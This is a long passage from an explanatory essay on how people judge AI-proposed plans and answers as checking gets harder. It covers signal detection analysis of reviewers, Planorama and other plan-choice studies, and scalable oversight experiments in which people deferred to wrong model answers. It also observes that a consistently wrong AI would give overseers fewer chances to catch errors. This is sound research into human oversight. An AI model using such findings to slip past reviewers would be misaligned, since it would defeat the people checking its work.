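An experimenter can ask reviewers to accept or reject each plan, or to choose between two. Paired choice makes a preference easy to see. If two plans are equally good and reviewers pick the one that is easier to evaluate 70 per cent of the time, they favour it. But paired choice doesn't show whether they would have approved either plan, and Hsee found that people weigh attributes differently when they compare options side by side than when they judge each alone. The pairs also need to include bad plans, because a reviewer who applies Bayes' rule, as in the noise model, pulls her estimates toward the average, and does so more for plans that are hard to evaluate. She will therefore tend to pick the easy plan when both are excellent and the hard one when both are poor.

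Accept-or-reject decisions are closer to most review work, and they show both kinds of error: accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one. But real reviewers can also give other answers, such as sending a plan back with questions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. Participants could answer "Not sure", but the accuracy calculation left those answers out. In a study of plan review, leaving out the plans that were sent back could hide a preference for easily evaluated ones, because reviewers probably send back the plans they find hardest to judge. A study should count answers other than accept or reject separately and follow those plans to a final verdict.

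### A worked example with 200 plans

Suppose an engineer reviews 100 plans that are easy to evaluate and 100 that are hard to evaluate. Half of each kind are good, and the experimenter knows which.

| | Easy plans | Hard plans |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Bad plans approved | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All plans approved | 55% | 50% |
| Approved plans that are good | 82% | 60% |
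| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 0.51 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.22 | 0.00 |

A manager who looked only at overall approval rates would miss how differently the engineer treats easy and hard plans. She approves 55 per cent of easy plans and 50 per cent of hard ones, but she rejects 20 good hard plans and only 5 good easy ones. She also approves twice as many bad hard plans as bad easy ones. The selection gap is 30 percentage points in favour of easy plans among the good ones and 20 points in favour of hard plans among the bad ones, and these gaps nearly cancel out in the overall rates.

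*Signal detection theory* separates two reasons for such a pattern. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a reviewer tells good plans from bad. The *criterion*, c, measures how readily she says yes:

*d′ = z(share of good plans approved) − z(share of bad plans approved)*

*c = −½ × [z(share of good plans approved) + z(share of bad plans approved)]*

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean. For the easy plans, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c is −½ × 0.44 = −0.22. For the hard plans, the two values are 0.25 and −0.25, so d′ is 0.51 and c is 0.

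The theory treats the engineer's impressions of good plans and of bad plans as two bell curves of equal width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, or d′, as the distance between their means in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, she can't tell good plans from bad. The criterion is the point above which she approves a plan, measured from midway between the curves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people taking advice from an AI, where a negative criterion means they tend to accept the advice and a positive one means they tend to reject it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs. If a study counts the bad output as the signal, the sign of the criterion flips, so a positive value means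 the reviewer tends to approve.

The formulas fail if a reviewer approves all the good plans or none of the bad ones, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so that 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51, or 99 per cent.

### Inability and reluctance

The engineer's sensitivity falls by three-quarters when plans are hard to evaluate, while her criterion moves only slightly towards caution. If she were as ready to approve hard plans as easy ones but no better at judging them, she would approve 34 good hard plans instead of 30, and 24 bad ones instead of 20. If she could judge hard plans as well as easy ones and kept her criterion at 0, she would approve 43 good ones and 7 bad ones. So she rejects good redesigns mostly because she can't recognise them,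 and persuading her to be more open-minded would add as many bad approvals as good ones.

A reluctant reviewer, who turns down most plans she cannot check, might approve 15 of the good hard plans and 7 of the bad ones. Her sensitivity would be about the same as before, at 0.56, but her criterion would be 0.80.

Two hundred plans are enough to detect the engineer's loss of sensitivity, which is four times its standard error, but not to establish that she is reluctant. The difference of 0.22 in her criterion has a standard error of about 0.20, so it could easily be due to chance.

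A shift in the criterion may not be a bias, even if it is large and well measured. The best criterion depends on how many plans are good, how harmful each kind of error is and how sensitive the reviewer is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. When half the plans are good and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best criterion is 0 at any sensitivity. By that standard, the engineer's criterion is right for the hard plans and slightly too lenient for the easy ones.

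If a false approval does three times as much harm as a false rejection, the best criterion is ln(3)/d′, which is 0.52 for the easy plans and 2.17 for the hard ones. A reviewer using these criteria would approve 71 per cent of good easy plans and 3 per cent of good hard ones, even with no prejudice against hard plans. To call reluctance to approve a bias, a researcher therefore has to know how much harm each kind of error does and show that the reviewer is stricter than that harm justifies.

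### Why the success of approved plans can mislead

Many organisations never learn how their rejected plans would have done, so one option is to look only at the approved ones. The economist Gary Becker proposed a method of this kind, now called the *outcome test*, for detecting discrimination in lending. If a bank demands more of minority applicants, the minority borrowers it accepts should repay more often than its other borrowers. By the same argument, if reviewers demand more of plans that are hard to evaluate, the hard-to-evaluate plans that only just pass should do better than the easy-to-evaluate plans that only just pass.

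The argument is sound for plans at the margin, but the test usually compares averages. In the example, 82 per cent of approved easy plans are good, compared with 60 per cent of approved hard ones, so the outcome test would suggest that the engineer holds hard plans to a lower standard. If her impressions follow the two bell curves, she holds them to a higher one. An easy plan that she only just approves has a 39 per cent chance of being good, compared with 50 per cent for a hard plan that she only just approves. The averages are misleading because she recognises many of the good easy plans with near certainty, and these raise the success rate for easy plans without showing what standard she set.

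Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police officers who search any driver with at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband. If white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance, and black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance, then 75 per cent of searches of white drivers will succeed and 50 per cent of searches of black drivers, even though the threshold is the same for both. In another of the paper's illustrations, which matches the engineer's situation, the threshold is lower for the group that is easier to judge (25 per cent against 30), and searches of that group still succeed more often (44 per cent against 39).

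Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combined two flawed tests, the outcome test and the *benchmark test*, which compares approval rates. They proved that when both tests indicate that the same group faces a higher bar, that group does face one, provided the groups' chances of success satisfy a technical condition. They expect the condition to hold when both groups are about equally hard to judge, and it held approximately in their data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches.

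The method doesn't work for plans, for two reasons. In the example, the lower approval rate for hard plans suggests that they face a higher bar, but their lower success rate suggests a lower one, so the combined test gives no answer. Even if the two rates had agreed, the result would have been unreliable, because hard plans are by definition harder to judge. In an illustration by Gaebler and Goel, lenders apply the same bar to everyone, but the group that is easier to judge gets fewer loans (38 per cent against 50) and repays a larger share of them (67 per cent against 62). Both tests then wrongly suggest that lenders are stricter with that group. Lu and Smits similarly pointed out that a difference in averages between two selected groups may come from their underlying values, from noise or from the bar, and that we can't tell which from the difference alone.

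To study marginal approvals, we can ask the engineer how confident she is in each approval and then look at the results of those she nearly refused. We can also assign plans at random to strict and lenient reviewers, since a plan that only the lenient ones would approve must be near the threshold for approval. This second method works only if reviewers differ in strictness alone. An engineer who approves more plans than her colleagues may have a lower threshold, or she may just make more mistakes. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022), a study of radiologists, criticises the standard methods for assuming that decision makers differ only in strictness, and develops a framework in which they also differ in skill.

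### Why someone has to carry out rejected plans

The approved plans in the example could also have come from a reviewer with a very different sensitivity. The company can see that 30 of the 50 hard plans she approved turned out well, but it doesn't know how many of the 50 she rejected would have. If 20 would have, her sensitivity is 0.51. If only 2 would have, she approved 30 of 32 good plans and 20 of 68 bad ones, and her sensitivity is 2.08, almost as high as for easy plans.

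The only way to tell these reviewers apart is to find out how good some of the rejected plans were. If the company carries out ten of the 50 rejected hard plans, chosen at random, each represents five plans. In the example, about four of the ten would succeed, which gives the correct estimate of 20 good plans among the 50. With such a small sample, though, estimates of 15 or 25 would be unsurprising.

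The company has to choose at random which rejected plans to test. If a manager picks the ones that look most promising, their success will make the engineer seem worse at judging plans than she is. The people who carry out the plans should not know her verdicts, or they may put less effort into the ones she turned down. Because some of the rejected plans are dangerous, the company should run them on a copy of the shop, not on real orders. A copy will miss some of the benefits that a redesign brings over several years, so the test may undervalue the plans whose rejection worries the company.

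### Other reasons for preferring simple plans

A reviewer who knows that the agent's patches are usually better than its redesigns will reasonably favour the patches, even when the plans being compared are in fact equally good. An experimenter can prevent this by making the share of good plans the same among patches as among redesigns, and telling the reviewers so.

Patches may also be less risky. Two plans can be equally likely to succeed even if one can be reversed in a minute and the other could lose a week's orders. The true value therefore has to include the damage a failure would do, and the experimenter should compare plans whose failures are similarly bad and similarly reversible. Otherwise, reviewers who are only avoiding risk will seem to prefer plans that are easy to check.

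Reviewers may hold simple plans to a lower standard. A patch only has to stop the double charges, but an engineer may expect a redesign to be worth the weeks of work it will take. Her approval of the patch is then weak evidence of how easily she could judge it. The experimenter can give reviewers written instructions that set one standard for both plans, such as approving any plan whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and check whether reviewers followed it. Familiarity and presentation cause a similar problem, because short plans are often also conventional and pleasant to read.

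### An experiment that could answer the question

The cleanest way to avoid all of these problems is to change how easy a plan is to judge without changing the plan, as Hsee did with the CD changers. Half the engineers reviewing a redesign could receive a working copy of the shop to try it on, and the other half could receive only the text. The redesign's quality, risk and length would be the same for both groups. A separate panel would check that engineers with the working copy judge plans more accurately and faster.

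A full experiment would cross this with two other factors, making eight conditions. Half the plans would be good and half bad, as determined by carrying them out. Half the reviewers would see the AI's *stated reasoning*, its written account of how it reached the plan. Each reviewer should judge a given plan only once, because she can't forget what she learned about it the first time.

Among reviewers who don't see the reasoning, the experimenter would measure the selection gap between easy- and hard-to-evaluate plans, separately for good and bad plans. The difference between these two gaps is the interaction between evaluability and true value, and it shows how much of the selection gap comes from poorer judgement. On the z scale, this interaction is the difference in d′ between easy- and hard-to-evaluate plans, while a shift that affects good and bad plans equally is a change in the criterion.

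To learn whether reading the reasoning helps, the experimenter needs the three-way interaction between true value, evaluability and access to reasoning. Suppose that the engineer's verdicts on easy plans stay the same with the reasoning as without it, and that her verdicts on hard plans change in one of these ways:

| Hard plans | Good approved | Bad approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
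| With reasoning, if it improves her judgement | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| With reasoning, if it mainly wins her trust | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.59 | −0.55 |

In both cases, the selection gap among good plans shrinks from 30 points to 10, so an experiment with only good plans could not distinguish the two cases. The two-way interaction between reasoning and evaluability cannot either, because it measures only whether reviewers become more willing to approve hard-to-evaluate plans in general. The three-way interaction with plan quality is large when the reasoning helps the engineer tell good hard-to-evaluate plans from bad ones, and close to zero when it makes her approve more of both.

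Such an interaction takes a lot of data to detect. With 50 verdicts in each of the eight conditions, even the large improvement in the table would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 800 verdicts in total, and more if each reviewer judges many plans, because verdicts from the same reviewer are not independent.

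## Experiments in which people choose between proposed plans

Four experiments resemble the engineer's choice between a patch and a redesign. In two of them people chose between AI-written plans, and in the other two experts scored research proposals, most of them written by people. None varied how easy an AI's plan was to judge while holding its true value fixed, so none directly tests the selection gap. They do show how well people's judgements match results, and whether people favour plans that are short, focused or familiar, which are often but not always easier to judge.

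### How often people pick the better plan

Balepur and colleagues used Planorama, a question-answering interface they built, to compare people's choices between AI plans with what happened when people followed those plans. The study had 126 users and 300 questions (half maths, half trivia), with two plans for each question. Users made 5,584 comparisons.

The researchers used only questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had answered wrongly without a plan. Four language models wrote the plans. The researchers told them to make the two plans for each question differ in detail, number of steps and strategy, and not to give away answers. A typical plan had about three steps. Users comparing plans could declare a tie. Users followed a randomly assigned plan one step at a time, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. About a third of the users made no comparisons and did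 about as well on the questions as the rest, so comparing plans first seems to have made little difference to performance.

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. A good plan might therefore look bad just because weaker users happened to receive it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. They treated each combination of a question and a plan as one exam item:

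*P(right first time) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (θ − β)))*

θ (theta) is the user's skill, β (beta) is the difficulty of the item, and γ (gamma) is how sharply the item separates skilled users from unskilled ones. If γ is 1, a user with a skill of 1 has a 73 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 50 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 1. For a user with a skill of −1, the chances are 27 and 12 per cent. A success by a weak user is therefore stronger evidence that an item is easy than a success by a strong one.

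A second equation uses the same skill and difficulty to predict the logarithm of the time taken. Users whose skill exceeds the difficulty should finish sooner. This equation uses only correct answers, because a quick wrong answer is weak evidence about a plan. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so a difference in difficulty between the two items comes from the plans. The plan with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

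By this measure, the plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0 per cent of maths pairs and 55.7 per cent of trivia pairs, counting a tie as half. Neither figure is clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because the margin of error with 150 pairs of each kind is about 8 points. Users also didn't know which plan would help them personally, since they were about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

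The result depends somewhat on what counts as helpful:

| Measure of helpfulness | Maths pairs where users preferred the better plan | Trivia pairs where users preferred the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and time together | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy alone | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Time alone | 61.3% | 56.3% |

Users had some idea which maths plan would be quicker, but could not tell which was more likely to lead them to the right answer. This fits quite well with Hsee's account of easy- and hard-to-evaluate attributes. Reviewers can count the steps in a plan and guess how long they will take, but the chance of a mistake is much harder to judge. If reviewers of larger plans behave the same way, they will choose mostly on the qualities they can easily judge, even when they compare two plans side by side.

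Some of the mismatch comes from the test results rather than the users, because only about eight people followed each plan and luck will sometimes have made the worse plan look better. Suppose one plan leads 90 per cent of people to the right answer and its rival leads 75 per cent. With eight attempts at each, the better plan would come out ahead about 78 per cent of the time. If every pair were like this, users would have picked the better plan in about 60 per cent of trivia pairs and 54 per cent of maths pairs, which is still poor. The engineer in the worked example, with a sensitivity of 0.51 for hard plans, would pick the better of two hard plans 64 per cent of the time.

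AI systems did little better. When asked which plan would help users more, GPT-4o was right in 58.7 per cent of maths pairs and 56.3 per cent of trivia pairs. Six reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would, were right in 51 to 60 per cent of pairs.

Experts may be better judges than students and volunteers from online forums, but the study of research ideas by Si and colleagues gives little sign of it. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Once researchers had carried out the ideas, 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the scores that reviewers had given the same ideas on paper:

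| Score from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure when judged on paper, but lower on all of them after researchers had carried the ideas out. The AI's ideas dropped significantly more than the human ones, but the final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. Within each group, the scores on paper were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. However, with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, the true correlations could be moderately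 positive.

This probably happened because reviewers scored many ideas on the assumption that they would work. One reviewer wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", then described how good the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, reviewers raised weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned before. The optimizer's curse that Smith and Winkler described does not apply here, because the executors received ideas at random instead of picking the highest scorers.

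Si and colleagues did not measure how hard each idea was to judge. If the AI's ideas were harder to judge, reviewers overrated hard-to-judge ideas rather than avoiding them. An engineer would make the same mistake by valuing the redesign as if it were certain to work. But the correlations were close to zero for both groups, so there is no good evidence that the AI's ideas were harder to judge.

The drop may have two other causes. The overall score of the human ideas fell too, so reviewers may hold finished projects to a higher standard. Also, six of the AI's ideas included studies with human participants, which reviewers liked but the executors replaced with cheaper automatic tests. Removing those six ideas did not change the main result.

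### A preference for short and focused plans

People's choices hardly matched results but could still follow a pattern. Balepur and colleagues looked for one using five features of each plan: the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap between the plan's words and the question's, the variety of the vocabulary, and a standard readability score.

Users preferred shorter plans. In maths, a plan's share of the votes relative to its rival's was about 12 percentage points lower for each extra step and about 2 points lower for each extra word per step. In trivia, the drops were 8 and 4 points. Users also tended to prefer maths plans with repetitive wording and trivia plans that reused words from the question. Together, the five features explained 12 per cent of the variation in users' preferences in maths and 14 per cent in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in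 maths and only 5 per cent in trivia.

In maths, users favoured shorter plans even though length had no detectable connection with how much a plan helped. This is the closest Planorama comes to showing a selection gap, if short plans are easier to judge. In trivia, however, plans with fewer and shorter steps did help users more (p = 0.02 for each), so users had a good reason to prefer them.

Brevity is a doubtful proxy for ease of evaluation in this study. Users expected to carry out the plan themselves within three minutes, so a shorter plan also meant less work for them, whereas an engineer reviewing a coding agent's proposal does not have to write the code. Even the longer plans took only moments to read, while the engineer would need days to review the redesign.

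A shorter plan can also be harder to judge. For one trivia question, users had to find the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand team, originated. They preferred the plan that used a single search, but that search led one of them to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. The single-search plan was quick to read, but it didn't show where the search could fail.

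Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* that people also preferred lean plans when they would not have to carry them out. The researchers studied what people want from a computer-operating AI agent that has just caused harm. The harms were hypothetical, in settings ranging from social media to traffic routing. A language model wrote the plans for repairing the harm.

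To find out what mattered to people, Li and colleagues first asked 20 participants to compare plans and explain their choices, and drew eight attributes from the answers. They then recruited 230 people in the United States who had degrees and said they could program. Each of them scored pairs of plans from 1 to 5 on every attribute and chose the plan they would want the agent to carry out. This produced 1,130 judged pairs. A logistic regression estimated how much each attribute affected the choice when the others stayed the same. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into a probability:

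| Attribute | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of choosing a plan that scores one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of carrying it out | 0.258 | 0.001 | 56% |
| Focus | 0.249 | 0.002 | 56% |
| Avoiding side harms | 0.089 | 0.357 | 52% |
| Communication | 0.086 | 0.230 | 52% |
| Respect for users' choices | 0.054 | 0.490 | 51% |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | 0.804 | 49% |
| Long-term resolution | −0.082 | 0.237 | 48% |
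| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | 0.002 | 42% |

People favoured plans they rated as fast and focused, and disfavoured those they rated as comprehensive. An engineer with the same preferences would choose the patch. But wanting speed is reasonable when an agent is still doing damage. One participant described the rejected plan as more thorough but wanted the agent to freeze a website at once. Speed also mattered more in scenarios about traffic routing, where delay does obvious harm. The speed ratings concerned how fast the agent could carry out the plan, not how fast a person could judge it.

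Focus is closer to evaluability, because Li and colleagues defined it partly as the absence of excessive complexity. But their definition also covered overreach and unnecessary changes, which a careful reviewer should object to even in a plan that is easy to check. Focus mattered most in scenarios about managing the energy use of cloud computing. Li and colleagues linked this to technical complexity, which would fit a preference for plans that people can understand. However, focus mattered second most in scenarios about online gaming, which is not obviously a harder subject than the others.

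The result for comprehensiveness is harder to attribute to urgency, because the regression already accounts for speed. People were choosing the less thorough of two plans that they rated as equally fast. Li and colleagues suggested that thorough plans may have seemed too complex or too slow. The ratings also probably overlap, since a plan that seems thorough often also seems likely to succeed, and a regression cannot cleanly separate their effects. That would explain why the same table, taken literally, implies that people did not care whether a plan would work. Participants also rated the plans they were choosing between, so some may have called a plan focused because they already liked it.

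Participants often disagreed. Two participants judged 130 of the pairs independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If both plans were equally popular overall, they chose the same plan about 57 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that people have different values. It could equally be noise in participants' evaluations, and we can't tell which from the ratings because nobody carried out the plans.

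A follow-up test suggests that the choices contained some useful information. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on them and had it pick one of ten candidate plans for each of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual desktop. An agent then tried to carry out the chosen plan. Other people watched recordings and chose between agents. Li and colleagues estimated from these choices that viewers would prefer this agent 67 per cent of the time over one working without a plan from the selection system. Some of that advantage may have come from having a written plan at all. The viewers were also told to consider the same eight attributes as the original participants, so they may have shared those participants' preference for speed and focus, whether or not it led to better repairs.

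### Familiar methods and novel proposals

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 pairs in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes 4 free throws (one point each) and 5 two-pointers per game.

The plan that most users preferred works with season totals. Free throws and two-pointers account for 60 and 150 points, which leaves 135 points from 45 three-pointers, or 3 per game. The other plan divides first to get points per game. The player scores 23 points per game, of which 14 come from free throws and two-pointers, and the remaining 9 come from 3 three-pointers. Both methods are correct, but only 30 per cent of the people who followed the preferred plan got the right answer on their first try, while everyone who followed the other plan did.

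Balepur and colleagues suspected that users chose the first plan because schools often teach people to add up before dividing. This is a plausible guess, but nobody asked the users. A familiar method is usually easier to judge because the reviewer has seen what results it tends to give. Here the familiarity was misleading, because users could see that the method was valid but not how often they would make mistakes when using it with larger numbers.

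Other mistakes had more to do with presentation. In one maths pair, every user preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct plan with a needless final step about rounding. For a trivia question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, users preferred a plan that involved finding his "biggest box office hit". Five people who followed it ended up on a page about *John Carter*, a film that lost money. Users could have found the fault in the maths plan by working through it, but they evidently judged it by its layout.

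If people prefer familiar methods, they should also mark down unusual ones. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Human researchers wrote all 150 proposals, which were about six pages each and described ideas for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 evaluators scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

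To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian to label each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a database of about 21 million published articles. After adjusting for topic, the applicant's publication record and the proposal's format, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

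The estimate of 2.67 points is very large, since the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. But without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The adjusted estimate also uses only 689 scores, because the researchers lacked background data on applicants from outside the university. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, which is few for a model that adjusts for individual keywords among other things.

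Boudreau and colleagues defended the estimate by noting that their adjustments explained nearly all the differences in score between proposals, leaving little room for a hidden factor. That is a fair point, but a model with many adjustments and few proposals could also fit that closely by chance. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledged that novel proposals may have had poorer prospects. Nobody knew how good the proposals were, so the lower scores for novel ones may have been a mistake or a sound judgement.

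In the same model, proposals that opened with an introduction or overview scored 1.85 points higher than those that did not. This estimate is as fragile as the one for novelty, and applicants who write good introductions may also have better ideas. If it is even roughly right, a page that helps evaluators navigate a proposal affects its score about as much as a large difference in novelty.

### When different people judge the same proposal

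The grant competition also produced a more reliable result, which goes against the idea that people favour what they can easily judge. The organisers assigned proposals at random, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare the scores that specialists and non-specialists gave to the same proposal. The proposal's true value was the same for both groups, but specialists should have found it easier to judge. The comparison therefore comes close to varying only how easy a proposal is to evaluate, which neither Planorama nor the harm-recovery study did.

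Evaluators who had published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points lower than those who had not. Boudreau and colleagues also measured how closely the keywords of each evaluator's publications matched those of the proposal. After adjusting for the proposal and for how harsh each evaluator was in general, they found that evaluators with the closest match gave scores 0.86 points lower than those with the most distant match. Scores fell steadily as the match got closer, and nearly all evaluators showed this pattern.

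Boudreau and colleagues explained that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults, while everyone can see its merits. They considered whether specialists were protecting their own work from competitors, but found no sign that the effect varied with seniority or with how novel the proposal was. Simple noise does not explain the effect either, because it would have changed the spread of the scores and not their average, and in the competition only the average differed.

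The result also does not match the model by Zhu and colleagues, in which people reject proposals that would take too much effort to evaluate. The evaluators in the competition could not do that, because they had agreed to score all 15 of their proposals, whereas an engineer with a full queue can turn down a redesign without reading it. When reviewers have to judge every plan, being easy to evaluate may put a plan at a disadvantage, because its flaws are easier to find. The engineer who built the shop's order system might see at once how the redesign could lose orders, while a newcomer would see only that it promised fewer faults.

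It is unknown whether the specialists were right to be harsh. They may have spotted real problems that others missed, or given too much weight to small ones. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores moved them by an average of 32 places out of 150, so the choice of evaluator mattered. Keyword matching is also only a rough measure of how accurately someone can judge a proposal, because specialists differ from other researchers in tastes and standards as well as knowledge.

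### Turning these experiments into a direct test

Giving some engineers a working copy of the shop would test the selection gap directly, but someone would first have to carry out every plan. Planorama's plans already have measured results, so new users could choose between the same pairs with much less work.

The program could pick one plan in each pair at random and let the user try its first step before choosing between the two. In the trivia question about the Auckland Aces, a user who tried the single search might discover that it led to the wrong page. To check that the trial made a plan easier to judge, the researcher could ask users to forecast how many people would succeed with each plan and compare the forecasts with the results. If users chose the plan they had tried in more than half of the pairs, they would be favouring the one they could judge better.

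With eight attempts at each plan and a success rate around 80 per cent, the measured difference between two plans has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so it is hard to be sure that two plans are equally good. Randomly choosing which plan each user can try avoids this problem, because each plan would be the easier one to judge for half of the users. About 200 independent choices would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of 60 to 40. A test of the selection gap would need more choices, because it must examine good and bad plans separately.

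## Experiments on checking AI output as checking gets harder

Most experiments on how people check AI output use single answers, such as a choice between two translations, instead of plans. They are still relevant because they show what people do when they can't tell whether the AI is right. An engineer who can't check an agent's proposed redesign can reject it for that reason, or she can *defer* to the agent, approving the redesign because the agent is usually right. Findings about how far people trust a system they can't check, and how often their own research exposes its mistakes, probably apply to plans too.

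The decision itself carries over less well to reviewing plans. A person who rejects one of two answers has to give the other, but an engineer who rejects a redesign can leave the shop as it is. A plan also contains many judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods for supervising AI usually split a hard task into subtasks and assume that a person can judge each one clearly, although some subtasks are still so hard that experts disagree. Parts of a plan can also share an uncertainty. If every part of the redesign depends on one guess about traffic, an engineer who approves ten parts separately has not made ten independent checks.

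### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

*Scalable oversight* means methods that help people judge AI systems more capable than themselves. In an encouraging early experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. The researchers thought that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

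After reanalysing the transcripts, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggested a less encouraging explanation in *Confirmation bias*, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A shorter version of their study, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), covers 399 conversations about multiple-choice factual questions. People who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.52 messages on average, compared with 5.60 for those who ended with the wrong one. People were right most often when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

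A person and an AI can together outscore either one alone, even if the person checks none of the AI's answers. Suppose an engineer faces 100 two-option questions, knows 30 of the answers and guesses the rest, so she gets 65 right on average. An AI gets 70 right, and does equally well on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 30 and copies the AI on the other 70, she gets 30 + 49 = 79 right on average. If the AI improves to 95 right, the same strategy averages 96.5. Once the AI knows everything she knows, her answers add nothing, and she copies every mistake it still makes.

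The transcripts fit this explanation but don't establish it, because people probably ask more about harder questions and also get more of those wrong. The strategy also can't explain the gains on Bowman and colleagues' other task, which gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. On that task, conversation length wasn't significantly related to accuracy.

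### Two experiments on questions that people could barely judge

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

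People got 55 per cent of the questions right on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have got 75 per cent by copying its answers. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Given the overall accuracy, they must have got about 82 per cent of the other questions right. Roughly speaking, they accepted 82 per cent of the model's right answers and 62.5 per cent of its wrong ones. Their sensitivity was about 0.6, close to the 0.51 of the invented engineer judging hard plans, but they were much more willing than the engineer to say yes.

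*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar figures for 122 low-confidence test items, where human judgement was most needed. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0 per cent of the time when it was right and 61.0 per cent when it was wrong.

Deferring to the AI makes sense for people who are poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, if all they want is a high score. The participants who questioned GPT-3.5 rejected about 100 right answers while catching 72 wrong ones. Three-quarters of the answers were right, so given how poorly they told right from wrong, they would have been most accurate if they had accepted nearly all of them. But a reviewer who accepts every answer catches no mistakes and so provides no oversight.

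Reading arguments for both answers made people defer less to the model. They finished with 73 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for those who had not read the arguments, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, people who read the arguments did better when the model was wrong (p < .001). In 20 of the 72 cases where participants caught the model's mistakes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. An AI that was wrong just as often but more consistent would give people fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

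The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions in similar fields over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 75 per cent were right. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to test its answer.

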